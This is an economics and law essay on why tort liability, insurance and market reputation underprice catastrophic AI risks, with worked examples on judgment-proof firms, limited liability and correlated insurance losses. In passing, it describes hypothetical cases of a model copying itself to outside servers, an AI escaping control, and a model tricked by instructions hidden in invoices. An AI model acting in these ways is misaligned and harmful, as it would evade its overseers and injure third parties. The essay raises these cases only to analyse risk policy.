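# Why market reputation and insurance cannot price catastrophic AI tail risks

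## What it means for a market to price a risk

A market prices a risk when a firm that runs a dangerous activity expects to pay for the harm that activity may cause. The firm might pay through court damages, insurance premiums, lost customers, or a lower share price. Because the danger is a cost to the firm, the firm has a reason to reduce it even if nobody orders it to.

The worry about advanced AI is that market discipline fails where the potential losses are largest. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), pay for some of the harm they cause. But a company can lose no more than it owns, an insurer cannot spread losses that strike all its policyholders together, and nobody would be left to sue if everyone died. On this view, the market leaves out tail risk, which is a small probability of a very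 large loss.

### Paying for other people's losses

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on outsiders rather than on the people who cause it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, gives an AI example in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A customer buys and uses an OpenAI product, and someone outside the deal may get hurt. The price reflects the developer's costs and the customer's demand but not the danger to outsiders, so the product sells too cheaply and the developer has too little reason to make it safer.

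A tax is more practical than a huge number of lawsuits when harm is spread thinly over many people, as with exhaust fumes. When harm falls on a particular person, the usual remedy is tort liability, the legal duty to pay damages to people one has wrongfully harmed. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject, gives the everyday examples of a driver who hits someone, a polluter, and the maker of a drug with a bad side effect.

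Courts use two main rules to decide who pays for an accident. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any accident he causes, and the victim need not prove carelessness. Under the negligence rule, the injurer pays only if his level of care (what he spent or gave up to make harm less likely or less severe) fell below the standard the court sets, known as due care. Negligence is the ordinary rule. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, which is Shavell's example.

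The economic case for either rule fits in one line of algebra. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The expected harm is *p(x)h*, probability times size, and the whole cost of the activity's danger to society is

*x + p(x)h*.

Under strict liability, a firm that spends *x* on care also pays for the harm, *h*, whenever an accident happens. Its expected cost therefore equals the total expected cost to everyone, and minimizing one minimizes the other. If *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, the minimum comes where one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, or −*p′(x)h* = 1. Each extra dollar of care saves more than a dollar before that point and less than a dollar after it.

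In a made-up example, a delivery firm is deciding how much to spend on its vans' brakes. With the original brakes, the fleet has a 10% chance each year of one serious crash, which would do $500,000 of harm to someone in the street.

| What the firm fits | Yearly cost of care | Chance of a crash | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | $0 | 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Better brake pads and discs | $8,000 | 6% | $30,000 | $38,000 |
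| The same, plus automatic emergency braking | $20,000 | 3% | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| The same, plus new brakes every three months | $30,000 | 2% | $10,000 | $40,000 |

The better pads cost $8,000 and prevent $20,000 of expected harm. Emergency braking costs another $12,000 and prevents another $15,000. The quarterly replacements cost $10,000 more but prevent only $5,000, so a firm that expects to pay for its crashes buys the first two measures and not the third. Anyone who weighed the pedestrians' losses and the firm's costs equally would do the same. A priced risk is one that the firm has reduced until further reductions would cost more than the harm they prevent. A good deal of risk can remain at that point, and some crashes still happen.

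A negligence rule leads the firm to choose the same brakes. Judges make a similar calculation using the Hand formula. As Harvard's *legal theory* page explains, a defendant is at fault if the burden of a precaution was smaller than the probability of the loss times its size. If the court sets emergency braking as the standard of due care, the firm spends $20,000 and owes nothing for the crashes that remain. If it spent only $8,000, it would be liable, at an expected cost of $38,000.

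The two rules lead to different amounts of the activity. Under negligence, the careful firm bears $20,000 of a true yearly cost of $35,000, and the people its vans hit bear the other $15,000. So it runs too many vans. Shavell calls this the activity level, as distinct from the level of care, and only strict liability controls both. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a later version of the survey, extends the point to anything a court would struggle to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. This matters for AI because the decision to train a more powerful model at all may create more of the danger than any lapse in the training. Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, which would bring them under strict liability.

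The formula treats rare disasters like any other risk. A 10% chance of $500,000 of harm and a one-in-a-million chance of $50 billion of harm both come to an expected harm of $50,000, so eliminating either is worth the same amount. But this assumes that the firm can pay for the harm. A delivery firm may be able to pay $500,000, but it could never pay $50 billion, and a firm has no reason to count a sum it cannot pay.

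### Four ways into the accounts

A risk can reach a firm's accounts through damages, insurance premiums, and what customers are willing to pay. Shavell points out that if buyers know exactly how dangerous a product is, they pay less for a more dangerous one, which gives the maker the right incentive to reduce the risk even without the threat of a lawsuit. This incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on third parties, who neither bought nor used the product and so have no purchase to withhold. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds across the theoretical literature that market forces reinforce liability when the victims are customers, but that deterrence depends far more on liability when they are strangers.

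The share price is the fourth channel, and it mostly reflects losses expected through the other three. Investors who expect lawsuits or lost sales pay less for the shares today. This is valuable because managers who own shares feel the loss at once, perhaps years before any verdict. But investors can only discount shares for lost sales or for payments that someone will eventually have to make, so the share price barely reflects risks that the other channels miss.

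### What insurers add

Trout notes that, by some estimates, liability insurers make 90% of all payments to tort victims. So in practice, firms usually face the threat of damages as a premium, the yearly price of an insurance policy.

An insurer can sell such policies because of pooling. Suppose it covers 1,000 delivery firms, each with emergency braking and a 3% chance a year of a $500,000 crash. It should expect about 30 crashes a year, and because one firm's crash doesn't make another's more likely, the count will fall between about 19 and 41 in 95% of years. A premium of $15,000 from each firm covers the average year, and an added margin covers bad years and the insurer's expenses. The insurer also protects itself with a policy limit, which is the most it will pay under one policy, and with reinsurance, which it buys from other insurers to cover its own worst years.

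Insurance can also weaken the incentive that liability creates. A firm with full cover no longer pays for its crashes, so it has little reason to buy better brakes. Economists call this moral hazard, the fall in care that follows when someone else bears the loss. How much care falls depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. If it can inspect the vans, it charges $30,000 for vans with good pads and $15,000 for vans that also have emergency braking. The firm then buys the $12,000 braking system to save $15,000 in premium, the same choice it would have made uninsured. If the insurer cannot inspect the vans, it sells only partial cover, so the firm still bears some of the loss and has some incentive to take care, though in Shavell's model usually too little.

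Some scholars go further and regard insurers as private regulators. The best-known statement of this view is Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the benefit of every loss it prevents, and an insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can undercut its rivals. Insurers therefore gather data, send engineers to inspect landfills and offer discounts for safer conduct. The paper's condensed version, the Cato Institute's *how insurance substitutes regulation*, gives the example of Lojack, a tracking device for stolen cars that often earned owners 20% off their premium. Such discounts put a price on each precaution, much as a tax on harm would, and leave the policyholder to decide whether the precaution is worth it. American car insurers also fund an institute that crash-tests new models. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker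 and Swedloff, 2012) counts seven categories of such tools.

Critics respond with cases of insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or coached clients in box-ticking to avoid liability. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tries to settle when each side is right by asking whether insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it, compared with liability without insurance. He argues that they can do so only where the insured firm's incentives are already flawed, since otherwise the insurer has nothing to correct. He sees the most promise in catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. Although he is hopeful about insurance, he thinks insurers are unlikely to achieve this for frontier AI unless governments intervene.

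### Three sizes of harm

How well any of this works for AI depends on how much harm is in question, and three sizes need separate treatment.

Courts and insurers routinely handle ordinary insurable losses. *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (Econofact, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its self-driving software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. Insurance can fall short even for these losses. The same article cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as its litigation might require. Still, in such cases there are victims to compensate, courts to hear their claims and a defendant able to pay.

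Catastrophic harm means mass casualties, or losses of many billions of dollars, that still leave a working society. Trout's example is a model that copies itself onto outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. His threshold is only $100 million, which a big developer could pay. If a larger accident killed a million people, the harm would come to about $10 trillion, because American regulators value a life at around $10 million (courts tend to award less per death). Weil believed in 2024 that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, a thousandth of that harm, so most survivors who sued would collect almost nothing.

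Extinction-level harm ends humanity, or at least leaves no courts, money or claimants. The standard example is an AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone. Weil groups extinction, the collapse of the legal system and losses too big to insure as "practically non-compensable" harms, but compensation fails in different ways for each. The damages paid after a catastrophe are too small, but none are paid after an extinction, so the case against relying on the market is stronger for extinction.

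Developers and researchers treat the two larger sizes as possible. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the panel defined catastrophe loosely. It counted a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, but also civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, for which no insurer would know how to settle a claim.

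Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its 1,580 respondents gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited had replied. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the Nobel-winning AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance within a decade not unreasonable and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

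These probabilities are uncertain, and those quoted to a decimal place are only survey results. The argument about markets does not depend on precise probabilities. Even if the chance of the million-death accident were one in a thousand, well below any estimate in those surveys, the expected harm would be $10 billion.

### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the case runs as follows.

1. A market makes a firm take proper care over a risk only so far as the firm expects to pay something close to the expected harm, whether through damages, premiums, customers or its share price.
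2. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested and no more, caps what a developer expects to pay in damages. Catastrophic harm can run far past the cap.
3. Insurers cannot fill the gap, because one flaw in a widely used model could strike many policyholders at once and exhaust the insurers' capital.
4. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to work out a premium, so even the cover they do sell may carry the wrong price.
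5. Customers and investors punish harm to customers and to profits, and do much less about dangers to third parties that have not yet come to pass.
6. Extinction-level harm leaves nobody to claim, pay or trade, so no payment afterwards can cast a price back onto the decisions that led to it.
7. Left to itself, therefore, the market gives developers too little reason to guard against catastrophe, and almost none to guard against extinction beyond their own wish to stay alive.
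8. No repair to the price, such as punitive damages or compulsory insurance, would close the gap, so governments must regulate the conduct directly.

Someone can accept the first seven steps but not the eighth, as Weil does, because he thinks a reformed tort law could control much of the risk, with rules alongside it. The premises about assets, insurers' capital and missing data could become false over time, since a developer worth a trillion dollars has far more to lose than a start-up, and insurers learn more about the risks. The premise about extinction does not depend on anyone's wealth.

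## Limited liability and firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A delivery firm that owns $2 million and owes $50 billion in damages will pay at most $2 million, leaving its victims largely unpaid. A firm whose assets are smaller than the damages it could owe is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that such a firm also takes too little care to prevent accidents, because it knows it will never pay the full damages.

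### The smaller of the harm and the assets

Someone with $30,000 to his name has no reason to distinguish an accident that leaves him owing $100,000 from one that leaves him owing $30,000. He loses everything either way. A firm that can pay for all the harm it causes minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm with assets *A* minimizes

*x + p(x)* × min(*h*, *A*),

where min(*h*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the formula in this form. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, *h* drops out of the calculation. The possible harm could grow a hundredfold and the firm would not spend a dollar more on preventing it.

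Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and could halve that chance for $2 billion a year. Doing so would prevent $5 billion in expected harm each year (0.5% of $1 trillion), so society should want it. A developer with $100 billion at stake would decline, because it would save only $0.5 billion in expected losses. If it had $1.5 trillion at stake, it could pay for the whole catastrophe, so it would save the full $5 billion and accept. The decision changes at a stake of $400 billion, where the expected saving equals the $2 billion cost.

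If the catastrophe would do $20 trillion of harm, the gap reopens even for the richer firm.

| Possible harm | Firm's stake | Yearly gain to society | Yearly gain to the firm | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | Declines the $2 billion measure |
| $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Accepts it |
| $20 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $100 billion | $7.5 billion | Accepts it, but would refuse any measure costing more than $7.5 billion |

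In the last row the firm would turn down a $30 billion precaution that was worth $100 billion to everyone else.

The ceiling also affects whether a firm takes up a dangerous activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility that owns $100 million and is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility might build the plant just because it cannot lose more than $100 million. The developer with $100 billion is in much the same position. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an expected harm of $10 billion a year, but the developer counts only $1 billion of it because it cannot lose more than $100 billion. If a new model would bring in $4 billion a year, the developer would release it, even though the expected harm is more than twice the gain.

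Negligence starts to produce proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does, which is slightly awkward for people who want strict liability for AI. If a court would treat the $2 billion measure as due care, a developer that adopted it under a negligence rule would owe nothing for any catastrophe that still occurred, while one that refused would face a 1% chance of losing everything. The measure therefore pays for itself once the firm has more than $200 billion in assets, since 1% of that is $2 billion. Under strict liability the firm owes damages even after taking care, so it adopts the measure only once it has $400 billion at stake. Shavell proves that this ordering holds generally. But a developer can only respond to negligence this way if it knows what a court would count as due care, which is hard to say for a technology this new, and negligence still leaves it free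 to do too much of the activity.

Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for full cover against the $1 trillion catastrophe would be $10 billion a year. For the developer with $100 billion, $9 billion of that premium would cover damages it would never have paid, so it is better off uninsured unless the law requires cover.

### Shares as options

Limited liability further reduces the most that victims can recover. The shareholders of a company with $100 billion of assets may together own trillions of dollars, but victims can collect only from the company, so *A* stays at $100 billion.

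Financial economists often describe a share in a limited company as a call option, which is the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price. The holder gains by buying if the thing is worth more than that price, and doesn't buy if it is worth less. Shareholders in a company that owes damages have the same choice, because they can let the company pay and keep what is left, or surrender it to the victims. If the company's assets are worth *V* and it owes *D*, their shares are worth *V − D* or zero, whichever is larger.

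An option becomes more valuable as the range of outcomes widens, because its holder gains more in the good cases without losing more in the bad ones. Suppose the developer with $100 billion can build one of two models. The cautious model earns $5 billion for certain. The ambitious model has a 99% chance of earning $10 billion and a 1% chance of earning nothing and doing $1 trillion of harm. On average, the ambitious model earns $9.9 billion and does $10 billion of harm, so it leaves society slightly worse off. But its shareholders have a 99% chance of owning $110 billion and a 1% chance of owning nothing. They prefer it because that averages $108.9 billion, compared with $105 billion for the cautious model. If they had to pay for all the harm, the cautious model would leave them about $5 billion better off on average.

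Pay in shares and stock options gives managers a stake in the same payoff as shareholders, who share in the gains from a risk but can lose no more than they invested. A chief executive may also care about his reputation or about the victims, apart from any effect on his pay.

### Making shareholders pay

One remedy is to let victims collect damages from the firm's shareholders. Courts occasionally do this by "piercing the corporate veil", which means holding a shareholder (often a parent company) liable for the company's wrongs. Shavell lists this among the remedies for judgment-proof firms, and thinks it works to the extent that the shareholder has assets to lose and some control over what the firm does.

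Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, law professors at Yale and Harvard, went much further in their 1991 article *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, proposing that shareholders should owe whatever damages the company could not pay. A bank that lends to a limited company knows the terms and can charge more interest or ask for a guarantee, but a pedestrian hit by the company's van never agreed to any terms. So the usual defense of limited liability, that it is a bargain between a company and its creditors, does not cover tort victims.

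Under their plan, shareholders would pay in proportion to their holdings. If the $100 billion developer caused $1 trillion of harm, it would leave $900 billion unpaid, and someone with $10,000 of its shares would owe $90,000. That shareholder would owe nothing extra if other shareholders went bankrupt, so investors could still spread their savings over many companies without checking on each other's wealth. The share price would fall in advance by the damages investors expected to pay. California applied a similar proportional rule to corporate debts in general until 1931.

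Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made the standard case for limited liability in 1985, arguing that it lets people buy a few shares in many companies without watching each one's managers, and that it keeps capital cheap. Hansmann and Kraakman designed the proportional rule partly to preserve those benefits. Later critics said the rule would be hard to enforce. Janet Cooper Alexander, a civil procedure specialist at Stanford, argued that courts would often lack jurisdiction over shareholders scattered across many states. Joseph Grundfest, also at Stanford, argued that the shares would end up with investors beyond the reach of American courts, who could ignore the liability and would therefore pay more for them.

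Congress could probably solve the jurisdiction problem by statute. Grundfest's objection is harder to answer, although it has less force when a few founders and large companies hold much of the stock, as at some AI developers, because courts can find them easily. Even without these problems, the plan would raise the limit on how much victims could recover but not remove it. If the harm came to $20 trillion, a holder of $10,000 of shares would owe nearly $2 million, which most such shareholders do not have.

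A cruder remedy is to ban firms with too few assets from the activity. Shavell finds that the best minimum asset requirement is lower than the full harm, because a higher one would exclude some firms whose work is worth more than the danger it creates. For a trillion-dollar harm, a requirement near the full amount would leave AI development to a handful of companies.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

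In 1990, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins published an early test of whether companies try to escape liability for slow, large-scale harms, such as cancer among workers, by moving the dangerous work into small firms with little to lose. They compared the growth of small firms in more and less hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for such harms expanded. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%. However, hazardous industries may have split into smaller firms for other reasons, and the number of firms does not measure how carefully they behaved.

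The Texas oil fields provide a cleaner test, and one that measures the harm itself. An oil well that has run dry can pollute the land and water around it unless someone plugs it. A small producer could pump the oil, close down and leave the plugging to the state. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a 2001 law that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape their debts through bankruptcy. It required them to buy a bond, a form of insurance that pays for environmental damage if the producer cannot. Insurers based the price on a producer's finances and safety record, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

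The rule took hold firm by firm, as each one came to renew its annual licence in the year from March 2002. The state regulator assigns the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to face the rule. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports what followed:

- About 10% of producers would have left the industry that year anyway, and the requirement pushed out roughly another 6%.
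- Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in the year of the change, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth the rate stayed at 7%.
- Output at the smaller firms, the bottom 80% by size, fell by about 5%. Licence renewals in the years before and after had no measurable effect on output.
- Firms that closed had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month between them. The number fell to about 3.
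- The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%.

The large producers' violations of water-protection rules barely changed, as Shavell's model predicts, because those firms could already pay for their damage. Some of the improvement came from better behavior and some from the worst small operators leaving the industry. Their production largely went to bigger firms with cleaner records.

The old incentive remains. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that American oil and gas wells often change hands, and that low-earning wells are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. After a transfer, wells produce about as much as similar wells that kept the same owner, but their new owners are less likely to plug them.

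These studies give good reason to think that the judgment-proof problem occurs in practice as well as in theory. But four-fifths of the Texas producers had revenue below about $1 million a year, and regulators already knew what harm an unplugged well can cause. The evidence therefore applies less directly to how a company with hundreds of billions of dollars treats the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

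### When limited assets make care cheaper

T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a shortage of assets can also encourage care. A firm that goes bankrupt after an accident hands whatever it has left to its creditors, including the victims. If it spent a dollar on precautions beforehand, it has a dollar less to hand over, so the victims have in effect paid for the precaution. If the chance of an accident is *p*, a dollar of care therefore costs the owners only 1 − *p* dollars on average. That is 50 cents when an accident is as likely as not, and Shavell concedes that a poor firm could in theory spend too much on care.

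The subsidy is very small when disasters are rare. If the developer with $100 billion could halve its 1% risk, the remaining chance of disaster would be half a percent, so the subsidy on its $2 billion measure would be worth about $10 million. The developer would need another $1.5 billion for the measure to be worthwhile. Trout adds, drawing on later work, that the subsidy applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, not to care that makes it less severe.

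### What AI developers could pay

Trout asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, a figure he chose because it is about the most that insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from 2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but that many start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, but it had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and by one estimate lost $5 billion, so its survival would have depended on whether investors put in more money or rushed to pull out. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was in a similar position.

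Trout was more confident about xAI, partly because Elon Musk, with a fortune of around $374 billion, backed it. That confidence seems too high, because limited liability means that Musk would not have had to pay the company's damages himself. He would have had a reason to pay them only if he thought the company was worth more than the damages.

These figures quickly went out of date. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $40 billion by the summer of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its June share offering. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in the autumn, according to the reporter Andrew Moran, and the market valued it at around $2 trillion. The $20 billion bill that might have bankrupted Anthropic in 2025 is about a quarter of what it raised in that offering.

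Anthropic could not pay anything close to $2 trillion in damages, though. A company's market value depends on its expected future profits, which would fall sharply if its model caused a mass-casualty disaster. Victims could collect its cash and the proceeds from selling its other assets. Trout notes that the start-ups' assets are mostly algorithms, know-how and people. Algorithms can be hard to sell after a default, and employees can leave for a rival because California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

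The victims would also compete with other creditors for Anthropic's money. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. If Anthropic broke those contracts, the suppliers could claim alongside the victims. Lenders with security over particular assets would come ahead of both. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. A loss that large can include accounting charges that use no cash, so it is a poor guide to how much the company has left. But even if Anthropic still held every dollar from the share offering and from the $65 billion it raised in May, that money would cover less than 15% of a $1 trillion judgment, and about 1.5% of the $10 trillion of harm in an accident that killed a million people.

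Anthropic's market value matters more as a deterrent than as a source of compensation. If the company collapsed, its shareholders would lose the full $2 trillion, whether or not any of it reached the victims. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, economists whose work Trout draws on, argue that owners protect future profits as well as present assets. If so, Anthropic has ample reason to spend $2 billion to halve the risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. This weakens the claim that limited liability makes AI developers careless. The most that Anthropic's owners could lose has risen more than thirtyfold since Trout wrote, and it now exceeds the harm from many of the disasters people worry about, though it is still a fifth of the harm from the million-death accident.

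The wish to protect future profits can also make a company less careful. Evans and Gilpatric find that a firm that mainly fears being bankrupted by an accident may take even more care than a richer firm would, while one that mainly fears poor profits takes less care than the judgment-proof model alone predicts. Trout thinks AI developers are in the second group, because losing to a rival is a more pressing danger to them than a rare disaster. Suppose that Anthropic is worth $2 trillion and could halve a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy it, but only by delaying a model and losing customers worth 1% of its market value. Its shareholders would refuse to give up $20 billion to save $10 billion, even if the disaster would do $20 trillion of harm to everyone else, which would make the delay worth $100 billion to them.

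Trout concludes that other distortions matter at least as much as judgment-proofness, reversing his position in earlier work. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He thinks competition and overconfidence drive them more. Overconfidence matters because the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Developers also underinvest in safety research whose benefits their rivals would share.

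He is probably right about liabilities of $20 billion, but he chose that figure to find out what insurers could do, and it is small compared with the harms at issue. No developer could pay a $10 trillion judgment. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects ordinary damages to fail when a developer cannot pay for the harm. Competition for customers makes the problem worse, and it would remain even if every developer could pay.

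### The expectation of a rescue

A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes might expect the government to save it rather than let it go under. Economists call the resulting loss of care charity hazard, and the standard example is a bank that takes bigger risks because it is too big to fail. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse. For this to apply to AI, he thinks, a disaster must be big enough to force an emergency response, and the government must regard the industry as too important to lose. The worst risks that experts describe would meet the first condition. He sees the second as increasingly likely, since administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as vital to the economy and national security. This gives investors a reason to expect a rescue, but it is not evidence that they do.

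A government rescue that protects shareholders reduces the amount they have at stake. The developer with $1.5 trillion at stake accepted the $2 billion measure against a $1 trillion catastrophe. If its shareholders expected the government to preserve 80% of the company's value, they would have only $300 billion at stake. Halving the risk would then save them $1.5 billion in expected losses, and they would decline the measure because it costs more than that.

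How a government rescue affects caution depends largely on whom it protects. When the US government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of nearly 80%, so the old shareholders lost most of what they owned while AIG's trading partners were paid. A rescue on those terms reduces caution less among shareholders than among lenders and suppliers, who might otherwise have charged a reckless company more.

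The government can also help a developer without bailing it out. It might contain the damage and look after the victims at public expense, or steer loans and contracts to the developer afterwards so that the industry recovers faster. In each case taxpayers bear a cost that the developer would otherwise have faced. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that such help was quite limited, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds.

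The public might also want the industry punished. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American reactor owners faced a political and regulatory backlash that hurt their profits and slowed the building of new plants. Trout points out that the more likely a backlash is, the less likely a bailout is. A developer that expects a backlash has more reason to be careful, but it still cannot lose more than it is worth.

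## Correlated losses and the limits of insurers' capital

A developer that could not pay a $1 trillion judgment might still be able to pay a yearly premium for insurance against one. If the insurer charged less for safer conduct, the premium would restore the incentive to act safely that the developer's limited assets take away. This works only if the insurer could pay the $1 trillion. Insurers routinely sell more coverage than they have assets to pay, which is safe only if few policyholders have claims in the same year.

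### Why pooling fails when losses strike together

The 1,000 delivery firms could buy cheap cover because their crashes were independent of one another. Correlated losses, which tend to hit many policyholders at once from a common cause, cost much more to insure, even when the average loss is the same.

Suppose an insurer sells *n* policies. The yearly loss on each has a standard deviation of *s*, which measures how far the loss typically strays from its average. Any two policies have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the total loss is *ns²* from the policies themselves plus *rs²* for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ways of pairing one policy with another. Dividing by *n²* gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

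*s²*(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*).

As the insurer sells more policies, 1/*n* shrinks towards zero. If *r* is zero, the variance shrinks with it, so a large insurer can predict its average loss almost exactly. But if *r* is above zero, the variance never falls below about *rs²*, however many policies the insurer sells.

If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100 million claim, the expected annual loss on each is $1 million and the standard deviation is about $10 million. If the losses are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is about $0.3 million. If each pair of losses has a correlation of 0.2, it is about $4.5 million, and selling another 9,000 policies would reduce it by less than $10,000.

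The insurer needs capital, meaning money of its own, to pay claims in a year when they exceed the premiums. Suppose it holds capital equal to 2.6 standard deviations of its annual claims, which is enough for all but one year in 200 if claims follow a bell curve, and its investors want a 10% return on that capital. Policyholders have to pay for that return on top of the expected loss.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of average loss | Capital per policy | Yearly premium |
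|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.3 million | $0.8 million | $1.08 million |
| 0.01 | $1.0 million | $2.7 million | $1.27 million |
| 0.2 | $4.5 million | $11.7 million | $2.17 million |

The expected loss is $1 million in every row, but the premium in the last row is twice the premium in the first. Even a correlation of 0.01, which an insurer would struggle to detect from a few years of claims, more than triples the standard deviation.

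The bell curve also understates the insurer's worst losses. A correlation of about 0.2 could come from a single flaw that hits all 1,000 policyholders once in 500 years, on top of a 0.8% yearly chance of an unrelated accident at each. In an ordinary year the insurer would pay about eight claims, or $800 million, and make a healthy profit. In a year when the flaw struck, it would owe $100 billion, more than eight times the capital in the last row of the table.

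To survive that year, the insurer would need nearly $100 million of capital for every policy, as much as each policyholder would need if it insured itself. Pooling would therefore not reduce the capital needed. That capital would cost about $10 million a year per policy, for cover with an expected payout of $1 million. Hardly anyone would buy it at that price, so the insurer would offer much less cover or none.

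### One flaw, thousands of claims

Nobody knows how correlated the losses from a catastrophic AI failure would be, because none has happened. The reason to expect a high correlation is that many companies depend on the same few models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that thousands of unrelated companies now use GPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama in software for hiring, lending, healthcare and legal research.

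Suppose 10,000 companies use the same AI model to pay their bills, and an update makes it follow instructions hidden in invoices. Criminals discover this on a Friday night, and by Monday they have stolen an average of $5 million from each company. The companies claim on their crime and cyber policies. Unpaid suppliers sue, so the companies also claim on their errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work. Some shareholders sue the directors, who have their own insurance. The stolen money alone comes to $50 billion. Dozens of insurers turn to their reinsurers, which are already handling other insurers' claims from the same event.

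The developer would bear little of the cost. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to what that customer paid it in the previous 12 months. People who are not customers could still sue for the full amount, but they could collect only what the developer had.

Ordinary software has already caused correlated losses. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Insurers coped, partly because most of the damage was a few days of lost business.

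Hurricanes strike many policyholders at once, but insurers can still cover them because a reinsurer that covers storms in Florida also covers earthquakes in Japan, and the two rarely do great damage in the same year. But a popular AI model has users in both places. In a white paper described in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that one flaw could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, leaving reinsurers with fewer unrelated risks to balance against it.

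An insurer could reduce the correlation by spreading its business over several models. If the 1,000 policyholders were split evenly among five models with unrelated flaws, only about a fifth of the pairs would share a model. The average correlation would fall from 0.2 to 0.04, and the standard deviation of the average loss would fall from $4.5 million to about $2 million. But the insurer would need to know which model each client used. The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for the London insurance market, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that insurers could not always tell whether a client used AI at all. Rival models may also share flaws, since their developers use similar methods and much of the same data.

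### How much insurers could pay

According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich, who works on emerging risks at the insurance broker Aon, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from an AI agent that went wrong at one company. He thinks they could not absorb a failure at the model's developer that caused a thousand losses at once. If each of those losses were as large as the first, the total would be $400 billion to $500 billion.

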